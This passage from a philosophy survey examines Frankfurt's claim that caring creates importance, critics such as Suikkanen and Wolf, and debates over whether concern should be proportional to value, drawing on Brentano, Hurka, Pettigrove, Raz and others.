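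To end the series, the defender of value has to say that the child's life has a great *amount* of intrinsic value, not just that it has some. The pleasure of an ice cream has intrinsic value too, but dropping the cone is not an important loss. Frankfurt might ask how much value is enough, and suspect that "enough to be important" assumes the idea it was meant to explain. But caring also comes in degrees. The father cares a little about whether the alarm is ugly and enormously about whether it works. If Frankfurt can say that things are more important to people the more they care about them, without naming a point at which importance begins, his opponent can likewise say that things are more important the more value they have.

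It is also unclear what counts as the difference a thing makes. If the child dies, one difference is that she no longer exists. If we count this, she could be inherently important, because the important difference would just be her existence and there would be nothing further to ask about. If we count only the difference she makes to other things, the third step assumes from the start that nothing is important in itself. One could argue in the same way that a thing is good only if it leads to something good, and conclude that nothing is good for its own sake. Anyone who thinks pleasure is good in itself would reject the first premise of that argument, and a believer in inherent importance can reject the corresponding premise here.

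Frankfurt's best reply draws on his modest conclusion. The argument is about importance *to a person*, and value seems unable to supply that, because many valuable things are not important to the baker. This does show that a thing's value is not enough to make it important to her. An opponent can agree and appeal to something more closely connected with her, such as what is good for her. Her health is good for her whether or not she cares about it. Frankfurt would ask why she should care about what is good for her. But if he accepts only answers that begin from something she already cares about, he is assuming what he set out to prove. The argument shows that importance must rest on something other than importance, but not that it must rest on caring.

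### Reasons we cannot recognise

Suikkanen, in *The Possibility of Love Independent Reasons*, finds another gap in the argument. He imagines a person wondering whether to love something new. To decide, she needs standards for telling which changes to her life would be significant. Frankfurt holds that she can get these standards only from what she already loves. Her inquiry therefore leads her back to those existing loves, and if she loved nothing, she could not begin it.

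Suikkanen accepts that people tend to deliberate this way. He objects that Frankfurt moves from a claim about which reasons a person can *recognise* to a claim about which reasons she *has*. The mistake is easier to see in a parallel argument about belief. We judge new evidence by what we already believe, since we have nothing else to judge it by. If Frankfurt's reasoning were sound, our existing beliefs would apparently determine what counts as evidence for us.

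Some Japanese soldiers on small Pacific islands believed until the early 1970s that their country was still at war with the United States. Whenever Americans showed them proof that the war was over, they had to dismiss it as enemy propaganda, given what they believed. Most of us would agree that the soldiers had excellent reasons to think the war had ended, even though they couldn't see them. Suikkanen suggests that a person's loves may hide reasons from her in the same way.

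Frankfurt could object that the two cases differ. The war had ended whatever the soldiers thought, but he denies that there are independent facts about importance for anyone to miss. This position is consistent, but the reply assumes the denial that the regress argument was supposed to support. He could also say that a reason must be able to move the person whose reason it is, so nothing can be a reason for someone whose loves give her no motivation to act on it. Suikkanen points out that Frankfurt would then be relying on a well-known argument of Williams's, which ties a person's reasons to motives she already has or could reach by sound deliberation. That argument is itself controversial, and Frankfurt's case would no longer depend on the regress.

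Suikkanen also thinks the strong conclusion is unbelievable in itself. His example is a man about to rape a stranger. If the man loves neither her nor any moral ideal that forbids such an act, then on Frankfurt's view he has no reason not to do it. Suikkanen says he is at least as certain that the man has a reason as he is of having hands. An argument that the man has no reason would need premises that are even more certain.

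Frankfurt does think nearly everybody cannot help caring about certain things: staying alive, avoiding crippling injury, having at least some contact with others, and being free from chronic suffering and endless boredom. But as Suikkanen observes, the attacker could have all of these concerns and act without harming any of them.

A different reply is that the act remains wrong, and the man wicked, whatever he loves. Frankfurt explains moral blame as a kind of anger at people who deliberately injure something we love, and we can be angry with a man who doesn't share that love. Williams similarly said that we could still call a husband selfish and brutal if he had no motive to treat his wife better. Suikkanen grants that we can still condemn the attacker, but thinks moral requirements become hollow if a person may have no reason at all to meet them.

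Frankfurt may have an answer in his remarks on why morality cannot rest on rationality alone. He says that we do not respond to sinners as we do to fools. If wrongdoing were a mistake in reasoning, it would show only that the wrongdoer reasoned badly, and morality is meant to reveal something deeper about people. This is a good point against philosophers who treat immorality as a failure of logic, but it is less effective against Suikkanen, because a man can have a reason and disregard it out of cruelty rather than foolishness.

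Other theories that base reasons on what a person wants can avoid the problem by counting every desire. Suikkanen describes one by Mark Schroeder, on which the attacker would have a reason to hold back if the attack would make him miss a train and, as a result, a news item about an old classmate. This solution is hardly attractive, and Frankfurt cannot use it because he denies that mere desires give us reasons. If a father who loves his son suddenly felt an inexplicable desire to kill him, Frankfurt says, the father would not have even a weak reason to do it. That seems right, but it leaves the attacker with fewer possible reasons to stop.

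Frankfurt's view allows harsher criticism of some preferences than one might expect. Hume wrote that someone who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched does not offend against reason. Frankfurt agrees that this preference involves no error of logic, but says that anyone who had it would be crazy. Such a person is willing to do what the rest of us could not bring ourselves to do in any circumstances, which Frankfurt calls a defect of the will. He even speaks of an "objective normative reality", by which he means that we cannot alter our deepest concerns at will, so they constrain us much as facts do. But he insists that the man who would destroy the world has not overlooked anything, which believers in independent reasons find hard to accept.

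Suikkanen's last worry is about how love could produce reasons. If a person had no reason to begin loving something, it seems strange that she should acquire reasons merely because she has begun. Frankfurt can say that nobody creates reasons at will, because love is involuntary. Suikkanen replies that this only makes love's power to create reasons more mysterious. An everyday example makes it less mysterious. I may have no reason to dislike the taste of coriander, but since I do dislike it, I have a reason to leave it out of the soup. A defender of objective value will say that my reason comes from the badness of an unpleasant meal. But the example still shows that an attitude we have for no reason can affect what we have reason to do, which Frankfurt's opponents can also accept.

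### Blindness and unworthy loves

Frankfurt holds that whatever a person cares about is important to him. One objection, raised in the 2002 article on the moral and the personal, is that caring can blind people to what is really important to them. Frankfurt can accommodate much of this. A runner who ignores knee pain because she is absorbed in training for a marathon is neglecting something important to her, since she also cares about being able to run in ten years. Frankfurt stresses that people often misunderstand both the things they love and their own wills. They may find that two of their loves conflict, or that loving something demands more than they expected.

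The objection is harder to answer when nothing the person cares about is at stake. Suppose a man was brought up to think that music is for other people. He has never listened to any properly and does not mind, but if he did, he would come to love it more than anything else in his life. We may want to say that music is already important to him, or at least that he is missing something important. In a footnote, Frankfurt considers counting what we *would* care about if we were properly acquainted with it, and says that his theory could easily accommodate the change. What this man would care about would still be a factual question, and the answer would depend on him, not on the merits of music.

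The change is still a concession, because what a person actually cares about no longer determines what is important to him. Suikkanen adds that the change is hard to reconcile with the regress argument. If we must be able to recognise important things as important given what we already love, then the man cannot yet recognise the importance of music. Frankfurt has to give up either that requirement or the idea that better-informed caring counts.

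The moral philosopher Susan Wolf has challenged Frankfurt on a different point. She argues that we need to consider whether what we love has objective value and is worth loving, not only whether we love it. In *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (2010), Wolf also includes objective value in her account of what makes a life meaningful, though two of the book's commentators, Nomy Arpaly and Jonathan Haidt, question whether this requirement is needed.

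A man might devote himself to restoring a dead dictator's reputation because he believes the dictator was a kind ruler whose enemies slandered him. Frankfurt can say that this love is misguided, because its object isn't what the man thinks it is. But the man might instead know about the prisons and the killings, understand himself perfectly well, and be devoted to the dictator's memory anyway. Wolf can say that he has given his life to something unworthy of it. Frankfurt can't say that the man has made a mistake, because he holds that once we have learned all we can about the things we love and about ourselves, "There is nothing else to get right." He can still oppose the man and condemn him in the name of what Frankfurt himself loves.

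Frankfurt accepts this. When people love incompatible things, he says, they may have no option but to separate or fight, and he regards that as a fact of life rather than a defect in his theory. He also values love apart from its objects, because it gives us ends to pursue for their own sakes. Without such ends, we would run from one means to another and never feel that we had achieved anything. Quinn accordingly reports Frankfurt's view that loving his children is itself important to him, as well as the children themselves.

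This explains why we need to love something, but it doesn't help us choose between the dictator and, say, a local orchestra, since either could give a man an end and keep him from drifting. Jech raises a related problem about wholeheartedness, the undivided commitment that Frankfurt recommends to everyone. He argues that it is desirable for everyone only if reason or some other source can give us grounds for loving certain things and not others. He proposes to find those grounds in affinity, an idea he takes from Augustine. The criticism has force even if we reject that proposal, because if the man knows that he is defending a murderer, it would probably be better for him to have some doubts.

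Frankfurt's strongest remaining defence is to ask how anyone could establish that a thing is worth loving without drawing on what she already cares about. This is a serious challenge to Wolf, but we again have to distinguish how people find out what is worthwhile from what makes it worthwhile.

### What survives if caring does not create importance

Suppose Frankfurt is wrong about the source of importance, and some things are important in themselves, perhaps because of their great value, and give us reasons to respond to them whatever we love. The baker may still recognise the value of marine biology without caring about it. That claim was about her mind, and no theory of importance makes judging and caring the same thing. The ice cream example also still holds, because wanting something for its own sake doesn't include wanting to go on wanting it, whether importance comes from us or from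 the world.

The claim that she makes no *mistake* needs more support, but it doesn't need the strong conclusion either. It is enough that there are more valuable things than anyone can care about. Caring about something takes time and attention, and a person who tried to care about every good she recognised would probably do justice to none. Someone who firmly believes in objective value can accept this. It is also compatible with Wolf's demand, since requiring that whatever we love be worth loving doesn't commit us to loving everything worth loving.

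The modest conclusion is easiest to state if some value does not depend on the person's caring. When the baker calls marine biology a fine pursuit and leaves it to others, she attributes to it a merit that does not come from any commitment of hers. If all value came from her own caring, marine biology would have no value for her to recognise. Frankfurt can allow for value that is independent of her caring, since he thinks the value love creates is value *for the lover*.

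Lack of room may excuse the baker from studying whales, but not from keeping her promises or paying her debts. A defender of independent reasons will say that she ought to care about these obligations whether she wants to or not. The modest conclusion is therefore most secure for goods that people may take up or leave alone. Even for these goods, lack of room explains only why she need not be devoted to all of them. It leaves open whether she should care more about the better ones among those she takes up, or care at least a little about those she leaves alone.

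## Whether caring should be proportional to value

Suppose the baker joins a choir and also takes up crosswords. She thinks choral singing is much better, but she cares more about crosswords. Frankfurt would see nothing wrong with this. Other philosophers would say that she cares too much about crosswords or too little about singing. They often argue that because a good thing merits a favourable response, a better thing merits a greater one. But it is hard to say what makes one response greater than another.

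### From "good" to "better"

The fitting-attitude analysis explains a thing's goodness by the attitude it merits. Brentano wrote of love that is correct. Ewing, in *The Definition of Good* (1947), wrote of a fitting "pro attitude", which could be choosing, wanting, liking or admiring. Scanlon speaks of reasons instead of fittingness. Tucker (2017), in *The Concept of Intrinsic Goodness*, rejects Scanlon's analysis but states it as the view that a thing is intrinsically good if its intrinsic properties give everyone sufficient reason to value it. Valuing involves different things in different cases, so we may love a person, hope for a state of affairs and preserve an old building.

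None of these definitions includes amounts. Relief from an itch and relief from a year of severe pain can both count as good under these definitions, but a defender of the analysis needs a further definition to explain why the second is better.

Tucker suggests, on Scanlon's behalf, that one thing is better than another if everyone has stronger reason to value it. This doesn't determine how strongly we should value anything, because having a strong reason to value something is different from having a reason to value it strongly. For example, someone at a window may have an excellent reason to be mildly pleased by the view but no reason to be overjoyed.

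Philosophers also disagree about whether value makes an attitude required or only appropriate. Perrine (2023) says in *Towards an Account of Basic Final Value* that it is appropriate to favour what is good for its own sake, and notes that others call such attitudes required. If such attitudes are only appropriate, the baker could ignore marine biology without falling short.

### Brentano on preference

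Brentano discussed the meaning of "better" in an 1889 lecture in Vienna. Moore wrote in a 1903 review of the English translation, *The Origin of the Knowledge of Right and Wrong*, that he knew of no discussion of the basic principles of ethics nearly as good.

Brentano compares love with judgement. We believe many things blindly, from habit or instinct, while other judgements, such as that I am now hearing a sound, are evident to the person who makes them. Strength of belief does not distinguish the two, since people can hold a prejudice with total conviction. Many of our likings are blind in the same way. One person enjoys a taste that another detests, and neither is mistaken. But if a species loved error for its own sake and hated insight, Brentano thinks we would not put this down to taste. We would say that these creatures hated something good, because we experience our own love of insight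 as correct.

Brentano denies that we should love better things more intensely, because he thinks this view leads to absurdities. It would imply that each good merits only a certain amount of joy, whereas he agrees with Descartes that nobody can love a truly good thing too intensely. And because our strength is limited, we would have to survey all the other goods before rejoicing in any one of them, to be sure of leaving enough for the rest. Someone who believed in God as an infinite good would have to love everything else infinitely little, which means not at all, since even the most intense human love is finite.

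Brentano defines the better thing as the one it is correct to *prefer*. Preferring is an attitude to two things at once. A mother may delight wholeheartedly in both her daughter's recovery and a fine evening, and still be ready to give up the evening immediately if her daughter needs her. Her readiness shows that she ranks them correctly, and we don't need to compare how intense her two delights are.

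Brentano thought we can see which of two things is better only in a few types of cases. We can see that a good is better than an evil, that it is better for a good to exist than not to exist, and that the whole of a good is better than a part of it. An hour of joy is better than a moment of the same joy. An intense joy is also better than a faint one, though this is the intensity of the joy itself, not of our love for it. But Brentano saw no way to tell whether an act of insight is better than an act of noble love. He also thought it foolish to claim that the pleasure of a good cigar, multiplied by 127 or 1,077, would equal the pleasure of a Beethoven symphony. If he is right, we can't care about these things in proportion to their value, because we have no ratio between their values to use.

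Brentano's claim that one cannot love a good too intensely is less convincing when the good is small. Pettigrove (2022), in *What Virtue Adds to Value*, imagines someone who loves a cup of coffee in the same way and to the same degree as she loves her child. Brentano can criticise her if she would hesitate to spill the coffee to save the child. But suppose she would spill it at once, yet feels the same rapture about both. On Brentano's account, her preference is correct and her love of the coffee cannot be excessive, but something still seems wrong with her.

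### Hurka's principle

The philosopher Robert Nozick held that something is wrong when the intensity of our response is out of proportion to the value of its object. Pettigrove reports that Hurka makes this idea precise in *Virtue, Vice, and Value* (2001), holding that if one thing is *n* times as good as another, we should love it *n* times as intensely. On Hurka's view, any other ratio makes the combination of the two loves intrinsically bad.

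Hurka uses "love" to mean desiring, pursuing or taking pleasure in a thing for its own sake, which requires less than caring does in Frankfurt's sense. The baker may be glad that other people study whales, and so love marine biology in Hurka's sense, without being committed to it.

Hurka's proportionality principle is part of a theory of virtue. He starts with goods such as pleasure, knowledge and achievement, and adds that it is also good to love a good for its own sake and to hate an evil for its own sake. The virtues are good attitudes of this kind. In *Right Act, Virtuous Motive*, Hurka explains that virtue and right action are related in different ways to some more basic moral concept, so neither defines the other. A person can therefore have defective attitudes even if everything he does is right.

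We add a rule about proportions because some faults appear only when we compare attitudes. Suppose a man wants his neighbour to recover from a stroke, and wants just as much to win a box of chocolates in a raffle. Each wish is for something good and would be beyond criticism on its own, but he is wrong to want them equally. Hurka (1997), in *Self-Interest, Altruism, and Virtue*, treats selfishness and self-abnegation as faults of this kind. A selfish person gives too large a share of his love to his own good, and a self-abnegating person gives it too little. Fetishism is the vice of loving something that has no value much more than some genuine good.

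Hurka allows that someone with slightly disproportionate attitudes may have done nothing wrong. People often can't control their attitudes. Even when they can, failing to improve them is wrong only if we must always produce as much good as possible, and it may be enough to produce a reasonable amount. He also considers a more lenient version of his principle, on which a mildly disproportionate division of love is still good and only a seriously disproportionate one is bad. On that version, the baker's devotion to crosswords might not be a defect.

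Pettigrove describes another argument for matching intensity to value, based on Christine Tappolet's theory that emotions are perceptions of value. An accurate sense of taste does not make soup seem saltier than it is, and on this theory an accurate emotion does not make a loss seem greater than it is. But Hurka's principle concerns the ratio between two attitudes, whereas the accuracy of one emotion does not depend on how strongly the person feels about other things. Someone who felt everything at a tenth of the proper strength would satisfy Hurka's principle even though all their emotions were inaccurate.

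### Dividing a hundred units of concern

Suppose that a woman has 100 units of concern to distribute and knows of three goods, worth 6, 3 and 1. Their total value is 10, so she should give 10 units of concern for each unit of value. She then learns of a fourth good, worth 10. The total is now 20, and each unit of value can receive only 5 units of concern.

| Value of the good | Concern before | Concern after |
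|---|---|---|
| 10 | – | 50 |
| 6 | 60 | 30 |
| 3 | 30 | 15 |
| 1 | 10 | 5 |

In general, if she has *C* units of concern and the goods she knows of are worth *T* in total, a good worth *v* receives *C* × *v*/*T*. The first three goods are as valuable as before, still in the ratio 6 to 3 to 1, but she should now care half as much about each. If she then learns of a thousand more goods worth 10 each, the total rises to 10,020, and the good worth 6 should receive about 0.06 units. A woman who loved her choir would apparently have to care less about it every time she read about another good in a newspaper. Brentano's argument about God had a similar result, but here every good is finite.

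The decline comes from the fixed supply of concern. Hurka's principle covers only ratios, so it would let her keep giving 60, 30 and 10 to the original goods and give 100 to the new one, if she had enough concern. Hurka leaves open whether a person's quantity of love is fixed, but says that someone who could love more and does not has a further failing. People probably can come to love more than they once did, but with countless goods even a growing supply must run out, and she would then have to care very little about each good or give up the ratios. Tappolet's theory gives the woman no reason to care less about her choir, but it has a different problem, since it implies that her emotions would be fully accurate only if she had an enormous number of them.

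Tucker mentions the restriction that people have reason to value only what they can value. Adding it as it stands does not help, because the woman can care properly about any one of the thousand goods, just not about all of them together.

Perhaps an agent should compare fewer goods. Hooker (1996), commenting on an earlier article of Hurka's, describes the proportionality principle as one for goods between which a person might have to choose. For example, if you could give either five units of pleasure to one person or ten to another, you should love the second outcome twice as much as the first, choose it, and still feel some regret for the person who gets nothing. Hurka adds that regret over a missing good should shrink as the chance of having it becomes more remote, so we don't need to mourn every opera that Mozart might have written if he had lived to seventy. But this covers only goods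 that do not exist. The happiness of people on another continent already exists, so it is not remote in this sense.

Counting only the goods that a person has in mind would be simpler and would keep the total small, but the right amount of concern would then depend on what she happens to be thinking about. A father who owed his daughter 90 units of concern at breakfast might owe her only 2 when the newspaper brought other goods to mind, and 90 again when he stopped thinking about them. The standard would also be too lenient for people who never think of anything better than what they are doing. Pettigrove gives the example of a student who considers devoting his life to making the world's largest ball of twine. If he had never thought about any greater good, his devotion would be perfectly proportionate. To criticise him, we would have to say which goods he ought to have thought about, which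 requires an account of what deserves attention.

A better defence is to understand concern as a disposition. The baker does not have to feel anything about most of the goods she knows of, but if singing is twice as good as crosswords, she should be willing to give up two evenings of crosswords for one of singing, other things being equal. She can have countless such dispositions without using up any feeling. Proportionality is then close to Brentano's view, since it concerns what she would prefer, but it also specifies how much of one good she should be willing to exchange for another.

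That exchange rate needs a scale that measures how good things are. Pinsent, replying to Pettigrove, doubts that there is one. A good apple may be juicy, a good car fast and a good person virtuous, and he thinks these are different kinds of goodness, not degrees of one kind. Burgess (2022), in *Virtues and Values, Without Disproportion or Dysfunction*, also says that the proportionality principle presupposes a single type of value. This is not quite right about Hurka, who allows several basic kinds of good, such as pleasure, knowledge and achievement. Hooker reports that Hurka defends a moderate number of kinds against the view that there are immensely many. But Hurka does need numerical ratios between these kinds. Without them, one could still say that we should care much more about what is much better, which is vague but enough to criticise the woman with the coffee.

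### One's own children and projects

Parents do not usually love their children in proportion to their merits. Pettigrove points out that a ten-year-old generally reasons better than her four-year-old brother and has more admirable traits of character, but we would think badly of a mother who loved the girl more for that reason, or who loved her patient teenage son more than his sarcastic twin sister. Pettigrove imagines a mother telling her child on the way to school that if he doesn't do his best, she will be obliged to love him less.

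He considers two ways of rescuing the principle. The first is that parents might respond to what a child could become. But most children fulfil only part of their promise, so most parents would have to love them less and less over the years, and the parents of a baby with a fatal condition would have to love it less from the start. The other is that every human being has enormous value. If that value is finite, the ten-year-old could still be worth a little more than her brother. If it is infinite, the differences may disappear, but then the principle would not give us the reason its supporters want for responding differently to honest people and liars.

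Hurka has a better reply. In his theory, we chiefly love a person's good, such as her pleasure or knowledge. An hour of happiness can be just as good for a four-year-old as for a ten-year-old, so a mother who wants it equally for both is caring in proportion, whatever she thinks of the children's merits. The principle therefore no longer requires her to rank her own children. But an hour of happiness is also just as good for a child in the next street, so the principle does require her to want the happiness of strangers' children as much as that of her own.

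Hurka's remarks on self-interest suggest how he might soften this. Most people think we may prefer a lesser good of our own to a somewhat greater good of someone else. Hurka says we can consistently accept this permission and add that a person who uses it has less good motives than she might have had. He might likewise say that a mother who buys her own son a bicycle does nothing wrong, although it would be better if she wanted a bicycle for every other boy just as much. But it is hard to believe this would make her better. If her son discovered that she felt no more for him than for any other boy, he would have good reason to be hurt.

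Another response is to treat value as relative to particular people. Hurka cites the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen as a defender of this view. If the view is right, a boy's happiness might have more value relative to his mother than relative to other people, and her greater concern for it would be proportional to its value. We would then need to explain why it has more value relative to her. If the only explanation is that she has more reason to care about it, the principle means only that she should care as much as she has reason to care, which nobody disputes.

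Tucker notes that a definition in terms of everyone's reasons seems to allow for partiality. A mother has stronger reason to value her own son than the boy next door, but other people don't, so it doesn't follow that her son is better. However, suppose a fire threatens one child in one house and five in another. It would be better for the five to survive than for the one, but the mother of the one presumably has stronger reason to value her own child's survival. Then not everyone has stronger reason to value the survival of the five, so by this definition their survival is not better. One could repair the definition by leaving out people with special ties to those involved. Amounts of value would then correspond to how much a stranger has reason to care, and we could not use them to decide how much a parent should care.

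Devotion to a project, like love for a child, may not have to be proportional to the value of its object. Pettigrove describes a scholar, Joan, who falls in love with the legend of King Arthur as a student and spends thirty years on medieval Welsh literature, though she could have chosen arguably worthier subjects. When she retires, her colleagues praise her dedication without asking whether she could have dedicated herself to something better. She could hardly have made that comparison beforehand, because people can appreciate many of the goods in a profession such as medicine or engineering only after practising it for years, and nobody has time to try every profession.

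A supporter of proportionality could say that Joan's enthusiasm allowed her to achieve more in Welsh literature than she would have in a more valuable subject that bored her. This may justify her choice of career, but Pettigrove replies that many people could have worked happily and successfully in several fields, and that we don't expect them to pick the most valuable. The defence also concerns how much good her love of the subject will do, whereas the original question was how much love the subject merits.

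### Reasons that do not come from the object

A doctor might advise a lonely widower to take an interest in something, and he might take up bowls. His health gives him a reason to care about bowls, but it does not make bowls better. This is the wrong kind of reason for the fitting-attitude analysis, like the threat of the demon who demanded to be valued. On the version of Scanlon's analysis that Tucker discusses, only reasons that come from a thing's intrinsic properties count towards its intrinsic value, and the widower's health is not an intrinsic property of bowls.

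This solution has a drawback. Wilderness seemed to be valuable for its own sake because no human being had touched it, but that is a relation to human beings, so the restriction prevents it from counting towards the wilderness's *intrinsic* value. The solution also helps us see what we can reasonably claim about proportionality, however. Being a woman's son is not an intrinsic property of a boy either, yet it is an excellent reason for her to love him. If some good reasons for caring do not come from the object's value, the amount of value cannot by itself determine how much a person should care, all things considered. At most, she should care in proportion to the value when she has no other reasons.

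Forgiveness is a less obvious example. Pettigrove notes that we have something to forgive only because someone has behaved badly. Even if he apologises sincerely, he may not have changed enough to deserve his victim's warmth, and she may give it anyway. Hurka could answer that she is responding to the value of being friends again. That may be true of some people, but others forgive because they are generous, without judging what the friendship is worth.

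Pettigrove agrees that the woman with the coffee and the man with the twine have gone wrong, so he does not want to abandon proportionality altogether. He considers replacing it with thresholds. An object would have to reach a certain value to be a fitting object of love or ambition, and above that level people could love it as much or as little as they liked. There might also be a ceiling, above which only a more intense attitude would be fitting. Joan's subject is well above the minimum for a life's work, and the ball of twine is well below it. But thresholds do not explain why one of two sensible flatmates falls in love with philosophy and the other with engineering. Pettigrove thinks we have to explain that by looking at the flatmates themselves, including their temperaments and personal styles.

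### Respect and engagement

In *Value, Respect, and Attachment* (2001), the legal and moral philosopher Joseph Raz distinguished several responses to value and held that only some of them are required of everyone, rather than asking how much of one response each good merits. He thought we should respect valuable things by acknowledging them in our thoughts, which includes not having attitudes at odds with their value. Respect also gives us reason to preserve them, or at least not to destroy them. People can also engage with valuable things, for example by reading a novel attentively, climbing a mountain or spending time with a friend. No particular person has to read the novel, although its value would be wasted if nobody did.

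Ruth can give chess the respect Raz had in mind. She doesn't sneer at her brother's friends, she would object if the council closed their club to save a trivial sum, and she avoids disturbing games in the park. She can respect thousands of other pursuits in the same way, since respecting something usually takes much less time than engaging with it. Raz's view therefore avoids most of the problem of limited attention. It can also explain why finding chess dull wouldn't justify sweeping the pieces off other people's boards.

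How much value a thing has still matters on such a view, since we plausibly have stronger reason to preserve better things. It may be roughly right that we should protect things in proportion to their value, even if it is wrong that we should enjoy them in that proportion. If a flood threatened a great library and a small collection of beer mats, and we could save only one, we should save the library. But we needn't prefer an afternoon in the library to an afternoon with the beer mats.

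The American philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues in his 2010 essay *Valuing* that valuing a thing for its own sake involves believing it is valuable, being open to various emotions about it, and regarding those emotions as appropriate. Tenen (2022), in *How Final and Non-Final Valuing Differ*, quotes a further element, a disposition to treat considerations about the thing as reasons when deciding what to do. For example, someone who values her choir feels anxious when it may have to close, thinks the anxiety is justified, and counts a rehearsal as a reason to leave work on time.

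Zhang, in *Does valuing ice cream sandwiches make one a true gourmand and connoisseur*, gives an example of someone who believes that something is good without having feelings or plans to match. A music lover has studied death metal and been to several concerts. She thinks it is good music, but it gives her headaches, and she decides not to go again. Her opinion of death metal may be as high as it should be. If she is at fault, it must be in her feelings or plans, and we need a reason to think that a true belief about the music obliges her to change them.

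Scheffler's account also suggests how a parent can be partial without overrating anyone. A mother who values her relationship with her son sees his needs as giving her reasons to act that other boys' needs don't. She can still believe that their happiness is just as good as his. Hurka would say that her desires ought to match that belief, but Scheffler would ask why they should if she also has reason to value the relationship itself.

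### When indifference is a fault

A man might accept that music is one of the greatest human achievements and yet feel nothing for it. Hurka would find fault with him, since Hurka regards indifference to something intrinsically good as intrinsically bad, but he need not say that the man has done anything wrong. Those who think that value *requires* a favourable attitude must also find the man deficient, at least if he is capable of having one. Perrine can regard him as blameless, because an attitude may be appropriate without being required. Scanlon's definition, as Tucker states it, supports the same view, since one can have sufficient reason to do something without being wrong not to do it. For Raz, too, the man is blameless as long as he respects music and the people who make it.

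Brentano would doubt that the man *knows* that music is good, and would probably regard him as unlucky. In his view, we learn that things are good by experiencing a correct love for them, so someone who has never loved music could only take other people's word for it. Brentano admitted that some good things may never arouse such love in us, and said that as far as our knowledge and practical concerns go, they might as well not exist.

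These more permissive verdicts are much less attractive if the man is indifferent to another person's pain. Suppose he finds a cyclist injured in the road, sees how badly she is hurt, and walks on because he would like to catch the earlier bus. It would be absurd for him to say that he recognises that her pain is bad but that caring about it doesn't fit into his life. The value of music doesn't depend on any particular listener, and nobody suffers if he stays away from concerts, whereas the cyclist needs help and he is the person there to give it.

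Hurka can say that the man is at fault both because he is indifferent to an evil and because his concern for the cyclist is out of proportion to his concern for the bus. A follower of Raz can say that the man fails to show even respect, because someone who sees that a person is in agony and treats this as no reason to do anything has not properly acknowledged the agony. Someone who holds one of the permissive views can therefore condemn the man without also condemning people who dislike music.

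Hurka observes that common sense condemns someone who prefers a trivial good of his own to a much greater good of a person immediately in front of him, but does not so clearly condemn him when the other person is in a distant country. Distance does not make pain any less bad. If a man may spend his evening on a crossword while thousands of people lie in pain in hospitals he will never see, it may be because he could do little for most of them, or because nobody could respond to so many people as he should respond to one person suffering in front of him. Neither excuse covers someone who could easily help a few of them and doesn't care to.

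## Pursuits that are worthwhile but unimportant

A crossword is a worthwhile way to spend an evening, but hardly anyone would call it important. Such pursuits may show that a thing can be good for its own sake without deserving much concern, but that depends on what we mean by "unimportant." We may mean that they have little value. We may mean that they are very valuable but that things would go no worse without them, perhaps because something else would take their place. Or we may mean only that they have no place in a particular person's life.

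These meanings lead to different conclusions about caring. Hurka would not object to someone who cared little about a crossword, if it is a small good, but he would object to a man who never reads fiction and is indifferent to a great novel. A good example should therefore change only one of these things.

### Games

In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer wants the ball in the hole, a result one can describe without mentioning golf. The rules forbid the easiest way to get it there, which is to carry it over and drop it in. The golfer accepts this restriction because there would be no golf without it.

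In *Games and the Good*, Hurka and Tasioulas give different explanations of how such an activity can be good for its own sake. Hurka points out that a ball's being in a hole is trivial, so the value of golf must lie in the process of getting it there. The rules make this difficult, and he counts success at something difficult as an achievement, which is intrinsically good. Hurka thinks there is further value when a golfer accepts the rules because they make the game difficult, since the golfer is then choosing a good activity for the feature that makes it good. We can test his explanation by imagining that the wind blows the ball into the hole, which produces the same result without anyone having done anything worthwhile.

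In a review of a book by C. Thi Nguyen, Hurka adds that a good game is difficult by absolute standards, not just harder than the task would otherwise be. If golfers only had to hop once before dropping the ball into the hole, they would be overcoming an unnecessary obstacle, but it would be no achievement. According to an essay in the New Statesman (2019), curing a disease is also more admirable if it is hard. But it is more difficult to tell how much of our admiration is for the difficulty with a cure than with a game, because a cure is also valuable for its result.

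Nguyen, in *Games: Agency as Art* (2020), is more interested in what he calls striving play, in which people adopt the goal of winning for the sake of the struggle. Tasioulas also thinks that play, rather than achievement, is the main good in games. Suppose a beginner plays chess badly, loses every game and enjoys all of them. Hurka will find little achievement here, but Nguyen and Tasioulas can easily explain why her games are worth playing. Hurka's view better explains the value in the games of a champion who no longer enjoys chess but still wins brilliantly. *Games and the Good Life* defends a view that includes both play and achievement, which seems right, since neither player is wasting her time.

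Striving play also helps explain how someone can sensibly be passionate about something worthless. A chess player may desperately want to save her bishop, and without that desire she would have no struggle to enjoy. After the game, she puts the pieces away and gives the bishop no further thought. In Frankfurt's terms, she wanted very much to save it but did not care about it, though she may care deeply about chess.

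Only the goal of a game has to be trivial. Mastering chess over a lifetime may be a considerable achievement, so not all games are small goods. A crossword is a better example, because solving one is usually neither very difficult nor very absorbing. But a supporter of proportionality can accept everything Hurka and Nguyen say about games, and add that we should care a little about solving a crossword and rather more about mastering chess.

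### Excellent work that nobody needed

Gerrit Dou was an outstanding seventeenth-century Dutch painter. Wolf (2010), in *Good-for-nothings*, imagines that he had become a chemist instead. He might have been just as happy. The country was full of fine painters, so the collectors who bought his work would have bought other paintings. Today's museum visitors would be enjoying some other picture just as much, since there is more great art than anyone has time to appreciate. Perhaps nobody would have been worse off, but Wolf still thinks it would have been a great shame if Dou had not become a painter.

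Wolf distinguishes two ways something can be good for people. A dermatologist is good for her patients in the ordinary sense because she cures their eczema. She is good for them in what Wolf calls the robust sense only if they would have been worse off without her. Dermatology is a popular specialty, so if she had gone into geriatrics, another competent doctor would have treated them. Wolf does not mean to belittle the dermatologist. She says it would be appallingly ungrateful for parents to tell a man who saved their child from drowning that somebody else would have done it.

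Dou and the dermatologist seem alike, but without Dou there would have been fewer excellent paintings, even if nobody had missed them. The dermatologist's patients would have had the same healthy skin without her, so her absence would not have changed the total amount of good. Whether having fewer excellent paintings would have made the world worse depends on whether paintings are good only because people benefit from them.

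Wolf argues that reading a great novel is good for us because the novel is good, and not the other way round. People seem to enjoy *The Da Vinci Code* more than *Middlemarch*, so if a novel's value depended on how much it benefited readers, *The Da Vinci Code* would apparently be the better book. One might answer that *Middlemarch* benefits its readers more deeply, by giving them insight into society or exercising their intelligence. Wolf replies that we count these as benefits only because we already think that insight and the use of our intelligence are good.

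Someone who agrees with Korsgaard that everything good must be good for someone could say that insight is part of a good life for creatures like us. Wolf admits that she cannot explain what is so good about beauty if it benefits no one. But she doesn't share Moore's view that beautiful things would be good in a universe without people. If humanity had died out, she says, there would be nothing further to regret in the destruction of the Louvre. On her view, a painting must have possible viewers to be valuable, but its value does not consist in what they gain.

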